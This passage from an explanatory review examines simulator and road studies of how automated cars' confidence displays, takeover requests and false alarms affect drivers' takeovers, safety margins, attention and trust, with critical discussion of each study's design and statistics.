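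Gaspar and colleagues think the blank screen confused people. Nobody had told the drivers it might happen, and on video some of them looked puzzled or worried. A driver who knew what a black screen meant might respond quickly, so the result doesn't settle whether locking screens before a takeover helps. It does show that a change like this can make drivers look up sooner without making them take over sooner. With the bar but no chime, drivers also looked up sooner but were not clearly quicker to take over. Look-up time alone is therefore weak evidence that a display works.

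### Confidence or an earlier warning?

Even if the display did make the chime group take over sooner, we wouldn't know whether knowing the car's confidence helped. The yellow bar showed drivers that the automation was less sure of the lane, but it also gave them five seconds' warning that something might be about to happen. The control group got neither piece of information, so this design can't separate their effects.

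The control group's dashboard was also unusually unhelpful. Its icon stayed green until the car was nearly out of its lane, although the automation had begun to lose the line five seconds before the takeover request. If a car can detect a lost line, its maker could improve on this without a confidence bar by having the car issue the request earlier. A fair test would compare the bar with a plain warning given at the same moment.

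| Group | Cue five seconds early | Sound with the cue | Information about confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | No |
| Bar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing: a plain "get ready" chime | Yes | Yes | No |

If drivers with the plain chime did as well as the chime group, the car would need only an alarm, as Bainbridge proposed for control rooms, and not a display of its confidence. If the chime group did better, the difference would show how much the confidence information helped. Among the groups that the Iowa team did test, the bar group and the chime group received the same information at the same time and differed only in the sound, yet only the chime group had significantly faster takeovers. This suggests that the sound accounted for much of the improvement, at least for people who were looking at a tablet.

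Hopkins's (2019) University of Toronto thesis, *Human Automation Coordination*, comes closer to separating the two explanations. It compared a continuous display of the automation's reliability, a simple takeover request six seconds before the failure, and no display. Some failures were predictable from cues in the surroundings, and others were not. Drivers did better with either the reliability display or the request than with no display. In predictable failures, they also appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the request.

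This is some evidence that the information itself helps, because here the comparison group also got a warning. Timing could still explain part of the difference, since a continuous reading can begin to fall more than six seconds before a failure, giving a driver who sees it fall longer to prepare. The display's benefit over the takeover request also appeared in failures that drivers could have anticipated by looking at the road, so it may have worked by making them look up and see the problem themselves.

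An older experiment on lane loss, *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016), fits this explanation. In it, 34 volunteers took a 32-minute motorway drive in a moving simulator. The car could lose track of its lane on 16 stretches. A notice of reduced confidence meant the driver should be especially watchful, while a separate request told them to take over. The researchers varied how often a failure followed a notice, whether the car drifted towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder, and whether drivers could see why it was drifting.

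Drivers were least likely to take over before the drift began when many notices were not followed by a failure and drivers couldn't see the cause. It made no difference whether the car was drifting towards traffic or an empty shoulder. When a failure followed every notice, fewer drivers responded late. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, a drawback that any display with false alarms may have.

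If the notices gave equal warning in every group, extra time can't explain these differences. Drivers must have used the notices' track record and what they could see through the windscreen to judge how much to trust them. That supports the idea that a confidence display conveys more than "get ready". But the experiment had three factors with two levels each, which left only about four people in each of the eight combinations. It also had no condition without notices, so it can't show whether having them was better than not, even though drivers in every condition found them useful and acceptable.

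This evidence suggests that drivers benefit most from a cue they can check against the road. When the bar turns yellow at the worn line, a driver who looks up sees the missing paint and knows why the bar changed. But on an unfamiliar stretch, glare that barely bothers a person can make the lines hard for the camera to detect. The driver then looks up, sees a good lane, and may go back to the tablet.

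### Displays that show a percentage

The Iowa bar showed drivers that confidence had dropped, but not what the drop meant in numbers. Noah, Gable and colleagues (2017) had already worked on that question in *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of Reliability Displays for Automated Lane Keeping*, which developed displays for this one function. A preliminary evaluation is useful for finding designs that drivers misread or dislike, but to test whether a display improves takeovers, researchers have to make the automation fail and compare drivers with and without the display.

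In a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, *Understanding Automation Handoff Impacts on Workload and Trust*, Noah (2018) compared no display with three ways of showing reliability: as a percentage, as a direct representation of a number, and as an abstract representation. Drivers first got used to the automated lane keeping on one drive. On another, it failed once and they had to take control. Trust in the lane keeping fell sharply after the failure in the group without a display. In the groups with displays, it fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant.

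Noah concludes that the displays helped drivers calibrate their trust, which is more than the result shows. If drivers' trust hardly changes after a failure, it may be well calibrated because the display had already led them to expect occasional failures, or they may just be slow to revise it. To tell which, we would need to know whether their trust matched the reliability that the display showed. A significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in another also don't establish that the two drops differ, which takes a direct comparison.

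The failure may not have involved the lane, either. Noah's thesis proposal (2017) describes a planned failure of the adaptive cruise control, which manages speed. Noah also measured driving performance, where drivers looked and how hard they had to work, but the thesis abstract reports a benefit from the displays only for trust.

These trust results seem to conflict with those from Iowa, where drivers without a confidence bar finished with the most trust. Both could be right if a display that shows uncertainty lowers trust from the start, so that trust falls less when the automation fails. Drivers without one may start with high trust and keep it when failures are announced, as in Iowa, where the car requested help six times out of eight. But their trust may collapse after a failure that surprises them. Nobody has tested this explanation, and differences in the simulators, questionnaires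 or kinds of failure could explain the results just as well.

### How often real dashboards admit to losing the lane

No team seems to have repeated the Iowa experiment on a real road or added the plain-chime group it lacked. But there is now evidence about one of its assumptions, that the display usually changes when the car loses a lane line. Many cars already have a simple version of this display, an icon that shows whether the lane keeping assistance has detected the lane markings.

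Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, examined this icon in 13 car models from three manufacturers, over 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of ordinary driving. They could not see what the cars' own cameras had detected, and nobody can say for every second of a drive whether the markings were clear enough to detect. So they used three imperfect signals: the icon, the confidence of a separate camera system watching the same road, and how hard the driver was steering. A statistical model estimates from the pattern of agreement among these signals how often the markings were really hard to detect and how often each signal was right. Doctors use the same method to assess several diagnostic tests when none is known to be correct.

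By this estimate, the icon showed the markings as lost in only 47% of the seconds when they were hard to detect, while the separate camera system's confidence was low in 80% of those seconds. In half of the longer episodes of low confidence, the icon never changed. The three makes also differed widely in how often their icons showed a lost lane, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to how each maker designed the reporting.

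The 47% depends on the assumption that the three signals' errors are independent. Two cameras facing the same low sun probably make some of the same errors, which tends to make both signals look more accurate than they are, so the true figure could be lower. The 47% is also a share of seconds, while the Iowa bar's 75% is a share of failures, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the Iowa display gave drivers exactly five seconds' notice of most failures, while the display in these production cars often gave none.

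Yang and colleagues also studied moments when the icon showed a detected lane but the separate system's confidence was low and the driver was not in control of the steering. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more than when the icon and the separate system agreed. The icon may not have caused this, since poor markings could make a car wander whatever its dashboard shows, and more wandering doesn't mean that the car left its lane. But the driver had reason to take the wheel at these moments, and the dashboard didn't show it.

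## Do other confidence displays improve takeovers?

Most experiments on confidence displays do not involve lane lines. The car's confidence drops because of fog, snow or the traffic ahead, and the driver has to avoid another vehicle rather than the shoulder. These experiments are still useful for the worn stretch of motorway because they fill some gaps left by the Iowa experiment. Several measured how safe the takeover was as well as how fast, and one compared a continuous display with a takeover request.

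The usual safety measure is *time to collision*, the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their speeds. A car 60 metres behind another vehicle and approaching it at 20 metres a second has a time to collision of three seconds. The lowest value during a takeover shows how close the driver came to a crash. Unlike takeover time, it depends on what the driver did after touching the controls.

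### A doubtful face and seven bars

The simplest of these displays was a cartoon face with a questioning look. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested it in a simulator with drivers who were also doing other tasks. One group saw the face when the automation was uncertain, and the other got no information about uncertainty. Every driver experienced both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation.

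According to Hopkins, the face appeared on the dashboard three seconds before a situation the car might not handle, and only some of those situations required the driver to act. The face therefore gave false alarms, as the Iowa bar did. She also says the automation controlled only the car's speed, which would make it Level 1, although the paper calls it highly automated.

Drivers who saw the face had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, by an average of 1.1 seconds according to Hopkins. They also seemed more aware of the situation and knew better that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more. A later paper on display design, *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018), reports that time to collision was shorter with the face and counts this as a safety improvement. This is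 probably a slip, because a shorter time would mean the car was closer to crashing, and the original paper clearly reports an increase.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a confidence display that stayed on throughout the drive. They had 59 drivers use a simulated car that steered and controlled its speed through snow. One group saw a column of seven boxes on the dashboard that emptied as visibility fell. A red marker beside the second box showed where the automation's performance was no longer guaranteed. Drivers with the boxes took over significantly faster when they had to, and they trusted the automation less. They also spent more time on other tasks and less time watching the road.

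Drivers in that experiment looked away more and still took over sooner, so both claims about confidence displays seem to hold for the same people. This is a good trade-off as long as the boxes empty before every failure, but a driver who has learned to rely on them is poorly prepared for a failure in which they stay full.

Not every display had this effect on attention. Hopkins describes an experiment by Stockert and colleagues (2015), who projected a bar below the car's speed on a head-up display. The bar turned from green to yellow to red as the adaptive cruise control's confidence fell. When the system failed, drivers braked four seconds sooner on average than without the bar. A gain that large suggests they were responding to the bar before the failure became obvious. They also did less of their non-driving task, as Beller and colleagues' drivers did in critical situations.

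Hopkins suggests that the difference may come from the amount of information on the display or the level of automation. The level of automation is a plausible explanation. In Stockert's and Beller's studies, the car controlled only its speed, so drivers still had to steer and couldn't look away for long. Helldin's drivers didn't have to steer or use the pedals until they had to take over.

### A heartbeat in the fog

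*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of how a confidence display changes a takeover. A simulated Level 3 car drove 34 people along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet fixed to the centre console. The fog varied between four densities, with visibility from about 1,000 metres down to 91. The researchers chose fog because its droplets scatter lidar pulses and because people who had never used an automated car would understand why it caused trouble.

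Half the drivers saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, with the rate shown as a number beside it. The rate rose from 50 beats a minute in the clearest air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the panel flashed red for half a second at each increase. The idea was that people's hearts beat faster when they make a difficult decision under uncertainty, so drivers would understand the signal easily.

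The automation failed once, near the end. A stopped vehicle blocked the lane while another vehicle was passing on the right. Both groups got the same takeover request, with sound, seven seconds before the collision. The researchers wanted a single failure because repeated ones would be unrealistic and make drivers more watchful.

| Average result | Without the heartbeat | With the heartbeat | Significant difference? |
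|---|---|---|---|
| Time from request to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 seconds | 2.09 seconds | No |
| Lowest time to collision | 1.64 seconds | 2.77 seconds | Yes (p = 0.032) |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | Yes (p = 0.010) |

With the heartbeat display, drivers did not clearly respond sooner, but they kept further from a collision and swerved less sharply. The two significant differences were 0.77 and 0.96 standard deviations, which researchers usually call medium to large.

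At 70 mph, a car covers about 220 metres in seven seconds, so if the fog was still at its thickest, the stopped vehicle was out of sight when the request came. It was still about 150 metres away when the average driver first touched the controls, so neither group could have been reacting to the vehicle itself. The advantage probably came from what drivers did next, and those who had been watching the road were more likely to know about the vehicle passing on the right.

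Eye tracking supports this. The researchers compared two 40-second periods before the request, the first with good visibility and the second in the thickest fog. In the fog, the share of time that drivers with the heartbeat spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, and the share they spent looking at the tablet fell by the same amount. The other group's attention did not change significantly in the same fog.

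Trust followed the same pattern. During the journey, the experimenter asked drivers how much they trusted the automation, as a percentage, and their answers rose and fell with visibility only if they had the heartbeat display. This is better evidence than the single questionnaire at the end of the Iowa drive because it shows trust changing from one stretch of road to another. But the answers followed the display, and one failure in 20 minutes is too few to tell whether they matched the automation's real reliability at each density of fog.

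Drivers without the heartbeat display took surprisingly little notice of the fog. The researchers had told everyone that the automation could fail, but people may not have realised that fog made failure more likely. If so, some of the display's benefit may have come from drivers learning this connection, and a sentence in the instructions could have provided part of that benefit. An experiment that told both groups about the effect of fog would show how much the live reading adds.

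The heartbeat display was at its maximum for 40 seconds before the takeover request, compared with 5 seconds of yellow for the Iowa bar. Drivers who saw the heartbeat therefore had extra notice, which could again explain part of the benefit.

The researchers also froze the simulation partway through the journey, blanked the screens and asked drivers about the traffic around them. The scene was laid out like the later takeover, but without the stopped vehicle. The heartbeat group got more answers right (p = 0.037). This result is less reliable than the eye-tracking result because the statistical test treats each answer as independent, although several came from the same person.

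### The effort of checking

To get these benefits, drivers had to keep checking the display. Before the takeover request, those with the heartbeat spent 12% of the time looking at it. They also completed fewer searches on the tablet than the other group, even when visibility was good and the heart rate was at its lowest. In interviews, they said they particularly disliked having to look at the display so often to catch any change, so the red flash evidently didn't spare them this as intended.

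Kunze and colleagues report this as higher workload, which is slightly too broad. Drivers answered a standard set of workload questions, including one about frustration, but only the one about effort showed a significant difference (p < 0.001). Their own heart rates did not differ from the other group's, so the fast pulse shown on the dashboard did not seem to alarm them.

The researchers doubted that drivers would keep up this effort for long if the car performed well. Bainbridge had made a similar prediction about control-room displays. A 20-minute experiment can't test whether they are right. This limit matters because the heartbeat only helps drivers who still look at it after several months.

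One remedy is a signal that drivers can notice without looking straight at it. Alexander Kunze's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, compares such a display with the heartbeat in another simulator experiment. The design was based on an earlier proposal to combine seat vibration with lighting at the edge of the driver's vision. Compared with the heartbeat, drivers using the new display glanced less often at the driving displays and the road to keep track of the automation, and reported less workload. Kunze concludes that the new display kept the heartbeat's benefits for driving and trust.

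The drop in glances is easier to establish than the preserved benefit, because it only requires finding a difference between two displays. Establishing that the benefit was preserved requires showing that nothing important got worse, and a small experiment can easily miss a loss. Still, this design suits the distracted driver on the worn stretch better than any gauge does, because someone looking at a phone can feel the seat but can't see the instrument panel.

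### Which part of the car is unsure?

A single confidence reading for the whole car doesn't show whether the steering or the speed control is in doubt, which drivers would need to know where a lane line is worn. Research on people who use several automated aids suggests that they merge their trust in them, so one unreliable aid can make them distrust the others. With a combined reading, a driver who sees confidence fall whenever the lane markings fade may switch off adaptive cruise control as well, even though it is working perfectly.

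Kunze's thesis also covers separate signals for separate functions, such as steering and speed control. Its simulator results raise a concern about workload, since the driver has more to read and interpret. Kunze responded by designing a display that places the signals on the view of the road. It shows uncertainty about steering as a coloured area along the lane, and uncertainty about speed control as bars across it.

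Kunze and colleagues ran the sorting experiment in their 2018 paper to choose how these graphics should change. Without any driving involved, they showed 46 people three versions of a graphic at a time, in a still or animated road scene, and asked them to rank the versions by urgency. For each of 11 properties, such as colour, size and flashing speed, they scored how closely people's rankings agreed, with 1 as the maximum.

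Changes of hue scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed, and faster flashing scored 0.90 for both. The overlay's position, which made the lane look wider or narrower, did worst for steering, at 0.57. This result is useful because a designer might otherwise choose a narrowing lane to show doubt about lane keeping.

The researchers first planned to ask about uncertainty and reliability, but people in their pilot studies struggled with those concepts, so the researchers asked about "urgency", which was more familiar. But a colour can make a driver feel that something is urgent without showing what the automation is unsure of or how likely it is to fail.

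More detail can also draw the driver's attention away from the road. Hopkins describes a comparison by Kraft and colleagues (2018) of two displays in a test vehicle. One showed only the set speed and whether the automated functions were on. The other added information such as whether the car recognised the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. Drivers accepted the detailed version more readily, but spent significantly more time monitoring the display than the road.

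### A falling gauge against an alarm

Hopkins's own experiment tested whether a confidence display does more than a takeover request, which most of this research does not test. She used Level 2 automation that failed at steering, so her results are also more relevant to a worn lane line than results from fog or traffic. Her 36 drivers, aged 25 to 30, had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. During short drives on a rural road, they could play a word-matching game on a touchscreen.

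All 36 participants drove both with and without a display, some starting with it and others without. For 19, the display was a takeover request that appeared six seconds before the failure, showing hands on a wheel and sounding a loud beep. The other 17 saw a version of Helldin's seven boxes in the corner of the simulated windscreen. The level shown began falling from the sixth box 26 seconds before the failure and passed the danger mark six seconds before it, with the same beep.

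The car failed in two ways. At a junction, it followed the right-hand edge line into a turning lane instead of going straight on. Hopkins calls this failure predictable because drivers had learned in training that it could happen and could see the junction coming. In the unpredictable failure, the car suddenly veered right on a straight road.

| | Takeover request | Reliability display |
|---|---|---|
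| Predictable: hands on the wheel before the failure | 95% | 100% |
| Predictable: took over before the failure | 37% | 94% |
| Predictable: average takeover, counted from the beep | 5.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Unpredictable: hands on the wheel before the failure | 100% | 94% |
| Unpredictable: took over before the failure | 41% | 82% |
| Unpredictable: average takeover, counted from the beep | 5.4 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

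(Hopkins measured takeovers from the failure. The times here add the six seconds between the beep and the failure.)

Both displays worked far better than none. Without one, no driver in either group took over before an unpredictable failure. After a request to take over, nearly everyone grasped the wheel, but most then waited to see what the car would do, whereas drivers whose gauge had been falling for 20 seconds usually took control before anything went wrong.

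After allowing for each group's results without a display, the reliability display brought takeovers forward by 1.8 seconds more than the request did in predictable failures, and by 2.2 seconds more in unpredictable ones. The display can't have helped only by making drivers look up and notice the junction, since the unpredictable failures happened on a straight road with nothing to notice. Drivers also steered significantly more steadily with the reliability display than with the request in predictable failures, but not in unpredictable ones.

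The displays were almost equal on the most important outcome, whether the car stays in its lane. In unpredictable failures, the takeover request, a loud beep six seconds ahead, cut the average time out of the lane by 1.59 seconds, and the reliability display cut it by 1.63 seconds. The reliability display's extra notice and earlier takeovers led to no clear improvement over the beep.

Hopkins warns that the comparison is unfair. A failure followed every fall in the gauge, so it worked as a countdown that started 20 seconds before the alarm. It never fell and then recovered, unlike a real lane detector's score, which would do so whenever a patch of shadow passed. The instructions also differed. She told drivers with the gauge that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the mark, while those with the request were told only to take over when it appeared.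 Some of the early takeovers may reflect that permission.

Two other features of the design make the results less certain. Drivers met the same kind of failure at the same place on the same road with and without a display, so they could have learned where it would happen. The groups also differed from the start. Before the predictable failure, 47% of the reliability group had their hands on the wheel even without a display, compared with 21% of the other group. Hopkins's statistics adjust for such differences in most results, but not in the percentages of drivers who took over early.

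### Safer gaps, less anticipation

Another Toronto experiment found a drawback that would not have been visible in takeover times. In *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, He, Kanaan and Donmez tested whether drivers of a Level 2 car could see trouble developing and prepare for it. They recruited 24 experienced drivers, with at least eight years on a full licence, and 24 novices, with less than three. The drivers could play the same word game as those in Hopkins's study.

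In one scenario, a lorry slows in the right-hand lane and the car behind it closes up. The shrinking gap suggests that this car may pull out in front of the driver, and the car then signals that it will. A driver who brakes or reaches for the controls before the indicator comes on has anticipated the event. Each driver faced eight such scenarios, four of which would end in a collision unless the driver acted.

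The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of 16. The first saw only whether the automation was on. The second saw a capability display, which showed up to four green bars across the road ahead. More bars meant that the vehicle in front could brake harder without exceeding what adaptive cruise control could handle. If the system couldn't handle the situation, the bars turned red and a takeover request sounded. The third group had all this plus a small diagram of the surrounding traffic and the paths other vehicles might take.

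When drivers had to act, those with the capability display kept a longer minimum gap to the vehicle ahead than those with the basic display, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). Those who also had the traffic diagram kept the longest gaps. But when the car could handle the scenario by itself, drivers with the capability display alone kept shorter gaps than either other group (p = 0.008 against the basic display).

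The capability display also made drivers less likely to anticipate events. In 128 scenarios, no driver in that group took any action before the event began. When preparation is counted as well as action, the odds that a driver anticipated an event were 3.8 times higher with the basic display than with the capability display. Drivers in the capability group looked at the signs of trouble on the road later and less. After those signs appeared, they spent more time on the game than either of the other groups. Some got ready and then waited for the request, as most of Hopkins's drivers did.

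The traffic diagram more than reversed this. Drivers who had it had 2.6 times the odds of anticipating an event compared with drivers who had the basic display. That makes sense because the diagram drew their attention to events on the road, whereas the bars showed only what the car could do about them. Experienced drivers benefited most from the diagram. They kept longer gaps with it than novices did, although they also took more long glances at the game.

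He and colleagues describe the second group's behaviour as a possible sign of overreliance. This group got both the capability bars and a takeover request that never failed, so it is unclear which was responsible. The reliable takeover request alone may have led drivers to stop looking ahead, and it could also explain the longer gaps. Separating the two effects would require a group that got only the takeover request, which the Iowa study also lacked.

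The display also had two bars along the edges of the lane to show that the car could detect the lines. Drivers knew that the bars would turn red and the alarm would go off if the car lost the lines. The car never lost them during the experiment, so we don't know how drivers would react to that part of the display.

### Ratings from an online study

The most recent of these studies, *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025), was less like real driving than the earlier ones because it used an online simulation, with 60 participants. (This is Lars Kunze, a roboticist, not Alexander Kunze from the heartbeat study.) Participants received takeover requests from a Level 3 car in different kinds of traffic and during different non-driving tasks. The car communicated its uncertainty through a preparatory alert before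 some of the requests.

Participants rated scenarios with the alert higher for notice time, how prepared they felt and how effective the warning was. They also better understood the reason for the takeover request. The alert made switching tasks modestly easier, but switching was still a problem when people were highly distracted. Without the alert, people's trust, tiredness and stress had more influence on the results.

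These ratings are better evidence of whether people would accept such an alert than of whether they would drive better after it. In He and colleagues' study, drivers rated the automation as more useful and more satisfying with the capability display than with the basic one, even though they anticipated least with the capability display. The preparatory alert is also close to a plain "get ready" signal, so its good ratings may have little to do with showing uncertainty.

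### How far the results agree

| Experiment | Level and cause of uncertainty | Display, and the alternative | Takeovers | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues | Speed control only, by Hopkins's account; unclear situations | Doubtful face; no face | Longer time to collision | Higher trust |
| Helldin and colleagues | Steering and speed automated; snow | Seven boxes; no boxes | Faster | Lower trust; more time on other tasks |
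| Kunze and colleagues | Level 3; fog | Heartbeat and request; request alone | Longer time to collision, gentler steering, no clear gain in speed | More effort; less time on other tasks |
| Kunze | Automated driving with other tasks | Peripheral display; heartbeat | Benefits kept, by the thesis's account | Fewer glances; less effort |
| Hopkins | Level 2; steering failures | Seven boxes with a beep; request | Earlier with the boxes; similar time out of lane | No clear difference in use of the game |
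| He and colleagues | Level 2; traffic conflicts | Capability bars and request; neither | Longer gaps when action was necessary, shorter when it was not | Less anticipation; higher trust |
| Tekkesinoglu and Kunze | Level 3; varied traffic | Alert and request; request alone | Ratings only | Better understanding of the request |

In all three experiments that measured safety margin, drivers with a confidence display kept a larger margin than those without one when they had to act to avoid a collision. This held for displays that used a face, a heartbeat and bars on the road, and even when the automation controlled only the speed. This consistency is the best evidence for confidence displays, and it makes the case for them stronger than the Iowa results alone would suggest.

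The results agree more on safety margins than on speed. Helldin's drivers took over faster, but Kunze's were not measurably faster. Kunze timed takeovers from the request, while Hopkins timed them from the failure. The amount of notice varied even more, from three seconds with the face display to up to 40 seconds with the heartbeat display, so we can't tell from these experiments whether one kind of display works better than another.

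A display's effect on trust doesn't predict whether it improves takeovers. Trust rose with the face display and fell with the seven-box display. Among drivers who had the heartbeat display, it rose and fell with the fog. Each group handled takeovers better than drivers without its display.

Small samples make the sizes of these effects uncertain. The heartbeat experiment had about 17 people in each group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is around one standard deviation or larger. The display may therefore have changed response time by too little to detect. The effects that did reach significance are likely to be overestimates, because only large differences reach significance in a small experiment. Calculated from the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the heartbeat display's gain in time to collision runs from about 0.1 seconds, which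 would hardly matter on the road, to 2.1 seconds, which could be enough to prevent a crash.

Testing in simulators also introduces a bias that larger samples wouldn't remove. Drivers had just learned what the display meant and met a failure within minutes, so checking it soon proved useful.

The displays were also unusually accurate. Kunze's heartbeat display followed the fog exactly because the software that drew the fog also set the heart rate. Hopkins's gauge fell before every failure, and the alarm in He and colleagues' study never missed an event. A real lane detector can score a tar seam as highly as a painted line, but none of these three experiments included a failure that happened while the display showed full confidence.

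## Can a confidence display make drivers complacent?

The usual worry about complacency is that a high reading gives drivers a reason to look away, which leaves them worse off if the car follows a tar seam and the reading stays high. Drivers may also start to ignore the display after too many false alarms, or watch it instead of the road. Reducing one of these harms can make another worse. For example, a display that turns yellow more readily will miss fewer failures but give more false alarms.

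### Looking away while confidence is high

Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, recorded where people looked during a simulated Level 3 drive. They had 215 participants, more than three times as many as the Iowa team. Each sat in a real car surrounded by screens, which showed a 14-minute film of a drive through city streets, along a highway and into the suburbs. One-minute documentaries played on a semi-transparent head-up display in the view ahead, and participants knew they would have to answer questions about them. The researchers told them to give priority to a second task, which was to press a button whenever they noticed one of the round signs edited into the film.

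There were four groups:

- The baseline group saw only the documentaries.
- The display group also saw bars beside the video, which changed size and went from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose.
- The interruption group had no bars, but when uncertainty was high, the message "check environment" replaced the picture while the sound continued.
- The combination group had both the bars and the interruptions.

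Eighteen experts watched the film and rated from moment to moment how unstable the situation was, and the researchers averaged their ratings to produce the uncertainty reading. Because the reading did not come from a car, the experiment can't show how people react when a car's own score is wrong.

| Group | Average time looking at the video area | While uncertainty was low or moderate | While uncertainty was high |
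|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 473 seconds | 430 | 44 |
| Display | 512 seconds | 465 | 46 |
| Interruption | 376 seconds | 352 | 25 |
| Combination | 355 seconds | 332 | 23 |

(The figures cover the 209 people with usable eye-tracking data. The last column is the difference between the other two, before rounding.)

The display group looked at the video for 39 seconds longer than the baseline group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.64). The confidence interval runs from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more, so the display may have made people look away from the road much more or slightly less. Gerber and colleagues write in their abstract that the display had negative effects when used alone, which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

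Interruptions had a clearer effect. Both groups whose video was interrupted looked at it significantly less than the baseline group (p = 0.019 without the bars and p = 0.002 with them). Most of the reduction came while the video was playing normally, so the missing picture does not fully explain it. After an interruption, people kept glancing at the road at fairly regular intervals, which the researchers call "echoes". The two interruption groups did not differ significantly.

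The last column of the table suggests that complacency may not explain the display group's behaviour. When the bars were red, this group looked at the video for about as long as people who had no bars. People who trusted the bars should have looked up at those moments. The group seems to have paid the bars little attention, though the researchers didn't test the difference between the two groups. Gerber and colleagues suggest that a display leaves viewers to decide whether to stop watching something they enjoy, whereas an interruption means they don't have to decide.

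Near the end of the film, a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road, and the display group was slow to look. This is weaker evidence than the viewing times because it comes from the first author repeatedly watching a video that combined each group's gaze. People may also have been looking at the road through the semi-transparent picture. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the added signs they noticed, how much of the documentaries they remembered or how usable they found the system.

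The experiment did not include a takeover, so nobody knows whether the display group would have taken over later or less safely. Its results also differ from those for the heartbeat display, which had drivers looking at the road much more in thick fog. The heartbeat panel flashed red at each increase, and the drivers using it were searching for targets on a tablet, which is probably easier to look away from than a film.

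Greater trust could also lead drivers to look away. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied 48 drivers in a simulator for *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, and found that those who trusted automation more paid more attention to visual tasks unrelated to driving. But the researchers grouped people by the trust they already had, so the result doesn't show that a display that raised trust would have the same effect. Trust ratings are also a poor guide to distraction, since Helldin's seven-box display lowered trust and drivers still spent more time on other tasks.

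### Ignoring the display after false alarms

When failures are rare, even a good display will give mostly false alarms. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* argues that because collisions are so uncommon, only a small proportion of a warning system's alarms will come before a real one, even if the system detects most threats and seldom sounds without reason.

As a made-up example of how this applies to a confidence display, suppose failures occur in 0.5% of minutes. The display turns yellow before 80% of failures, but also in 5% of minutes without a failure.

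| In 10,000 minutes | A failure follows | No failure follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| Green | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |

The driver sees yellow about three times an hour, and usually nothing happens. The chance that a yellow minute precedes a failure is 40 ÷ 538, or about 7%.

Such a display would still be informative. A failure follows about one green minute in 950 and is roughly 70 times as likely after a yellow minute. Looking up whenever the display turns yellow would take little effort, but drivers may stop doing it when it is nearly always unnecessary.

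A stricter display might turn yellow before only 40% of failures and in 1% of other minutes. About 17% of its yellow minutes would precede a failure, which is better, but 60% of failures would come while it was green. In the Iowa experiment, 60% of the yellow warnings were right, partly because the researchers made the car fail about once every five minutes. A car on sale would have to fail much less often, so a far higher proportion of its warnings would be false alarms.

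Some unneeded alarms may do more damage than others. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which drivers can't connect to any threat, from *unnecessary alarms*, where the system judges a situation hazardous and the driver doesn't. A driver can see why the display turns yellow at a worn lane line, even if the car then copes. But if it turns yellow because of glare that hardly bothers a person, it will seem to have changed for no reason.

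The experiments had different results on how much false alarms matter. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022), people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car and rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. The drive included eight events. Average trust was 7.97 in the group whose eight takeover requests were all genuine. It was 7.70, not significantly lower, in the group that had four false alarms, but 5.60 in the group whose car missed four of the eight hazards.

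So missed hazards lowered people's trust in the car much more than false alarms did. However, the researchers had warned the people who got false alarms that these could happen, and drivers who trust the car don't necessarily respond promptly. In the older experiment with notices of reduced confidence, drivers were more likely to respond late when nothing happened after many of the notices.

### When the car gives wrong information

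Drivers can respond more slowly to unreliable messages even if they still obey them. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put a small talking robot in a simulated Level 3 car to announce events and ask the driver to take over. Everything it told 15 of the drivers was accurate, but for the other 15, one of every three pieces of information about an event was wrong.

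Drivers took 1.54 seconds on average to take over with the accurate robot and 2.45 seconds with the inaccurate one (p = 0.037). The researchers measured from the end of the words "please take over" until the driver switched off the automation. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 27 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. The researchers suggest that drivers with the inaccurate robot looked at the road for confirmation before acting, but they didn't track eye movements to check this.

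Across both groups, drivers complied with all but nine of 240 requests. Those with the inaccurate robot complied significantly less often only when it gave a brief message and left them to ask for more. Their trust ratings weren't significantly lower, so the researchers would have missed the delay if they had relied on a questionnaire.

Taylor and colleagues varied the accuracy of spoken information and didn't test a confidence display. But a display that often turns yellow for no visible reason might have a similar effect, because drivers who have learned to doubt it may want to check a genuine takeover request before acting on it.

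Wrong information can also change what people think of the driving itself. In an experiment in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), participants rated their confidence in an automated car's driving ability after it explained its actions. The average rating was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 with some errors and 2.84 with more errors, although the car drove the same way each time. False alarms from a lane display might lead drivers to think the steering is worse than it is and switch it off.

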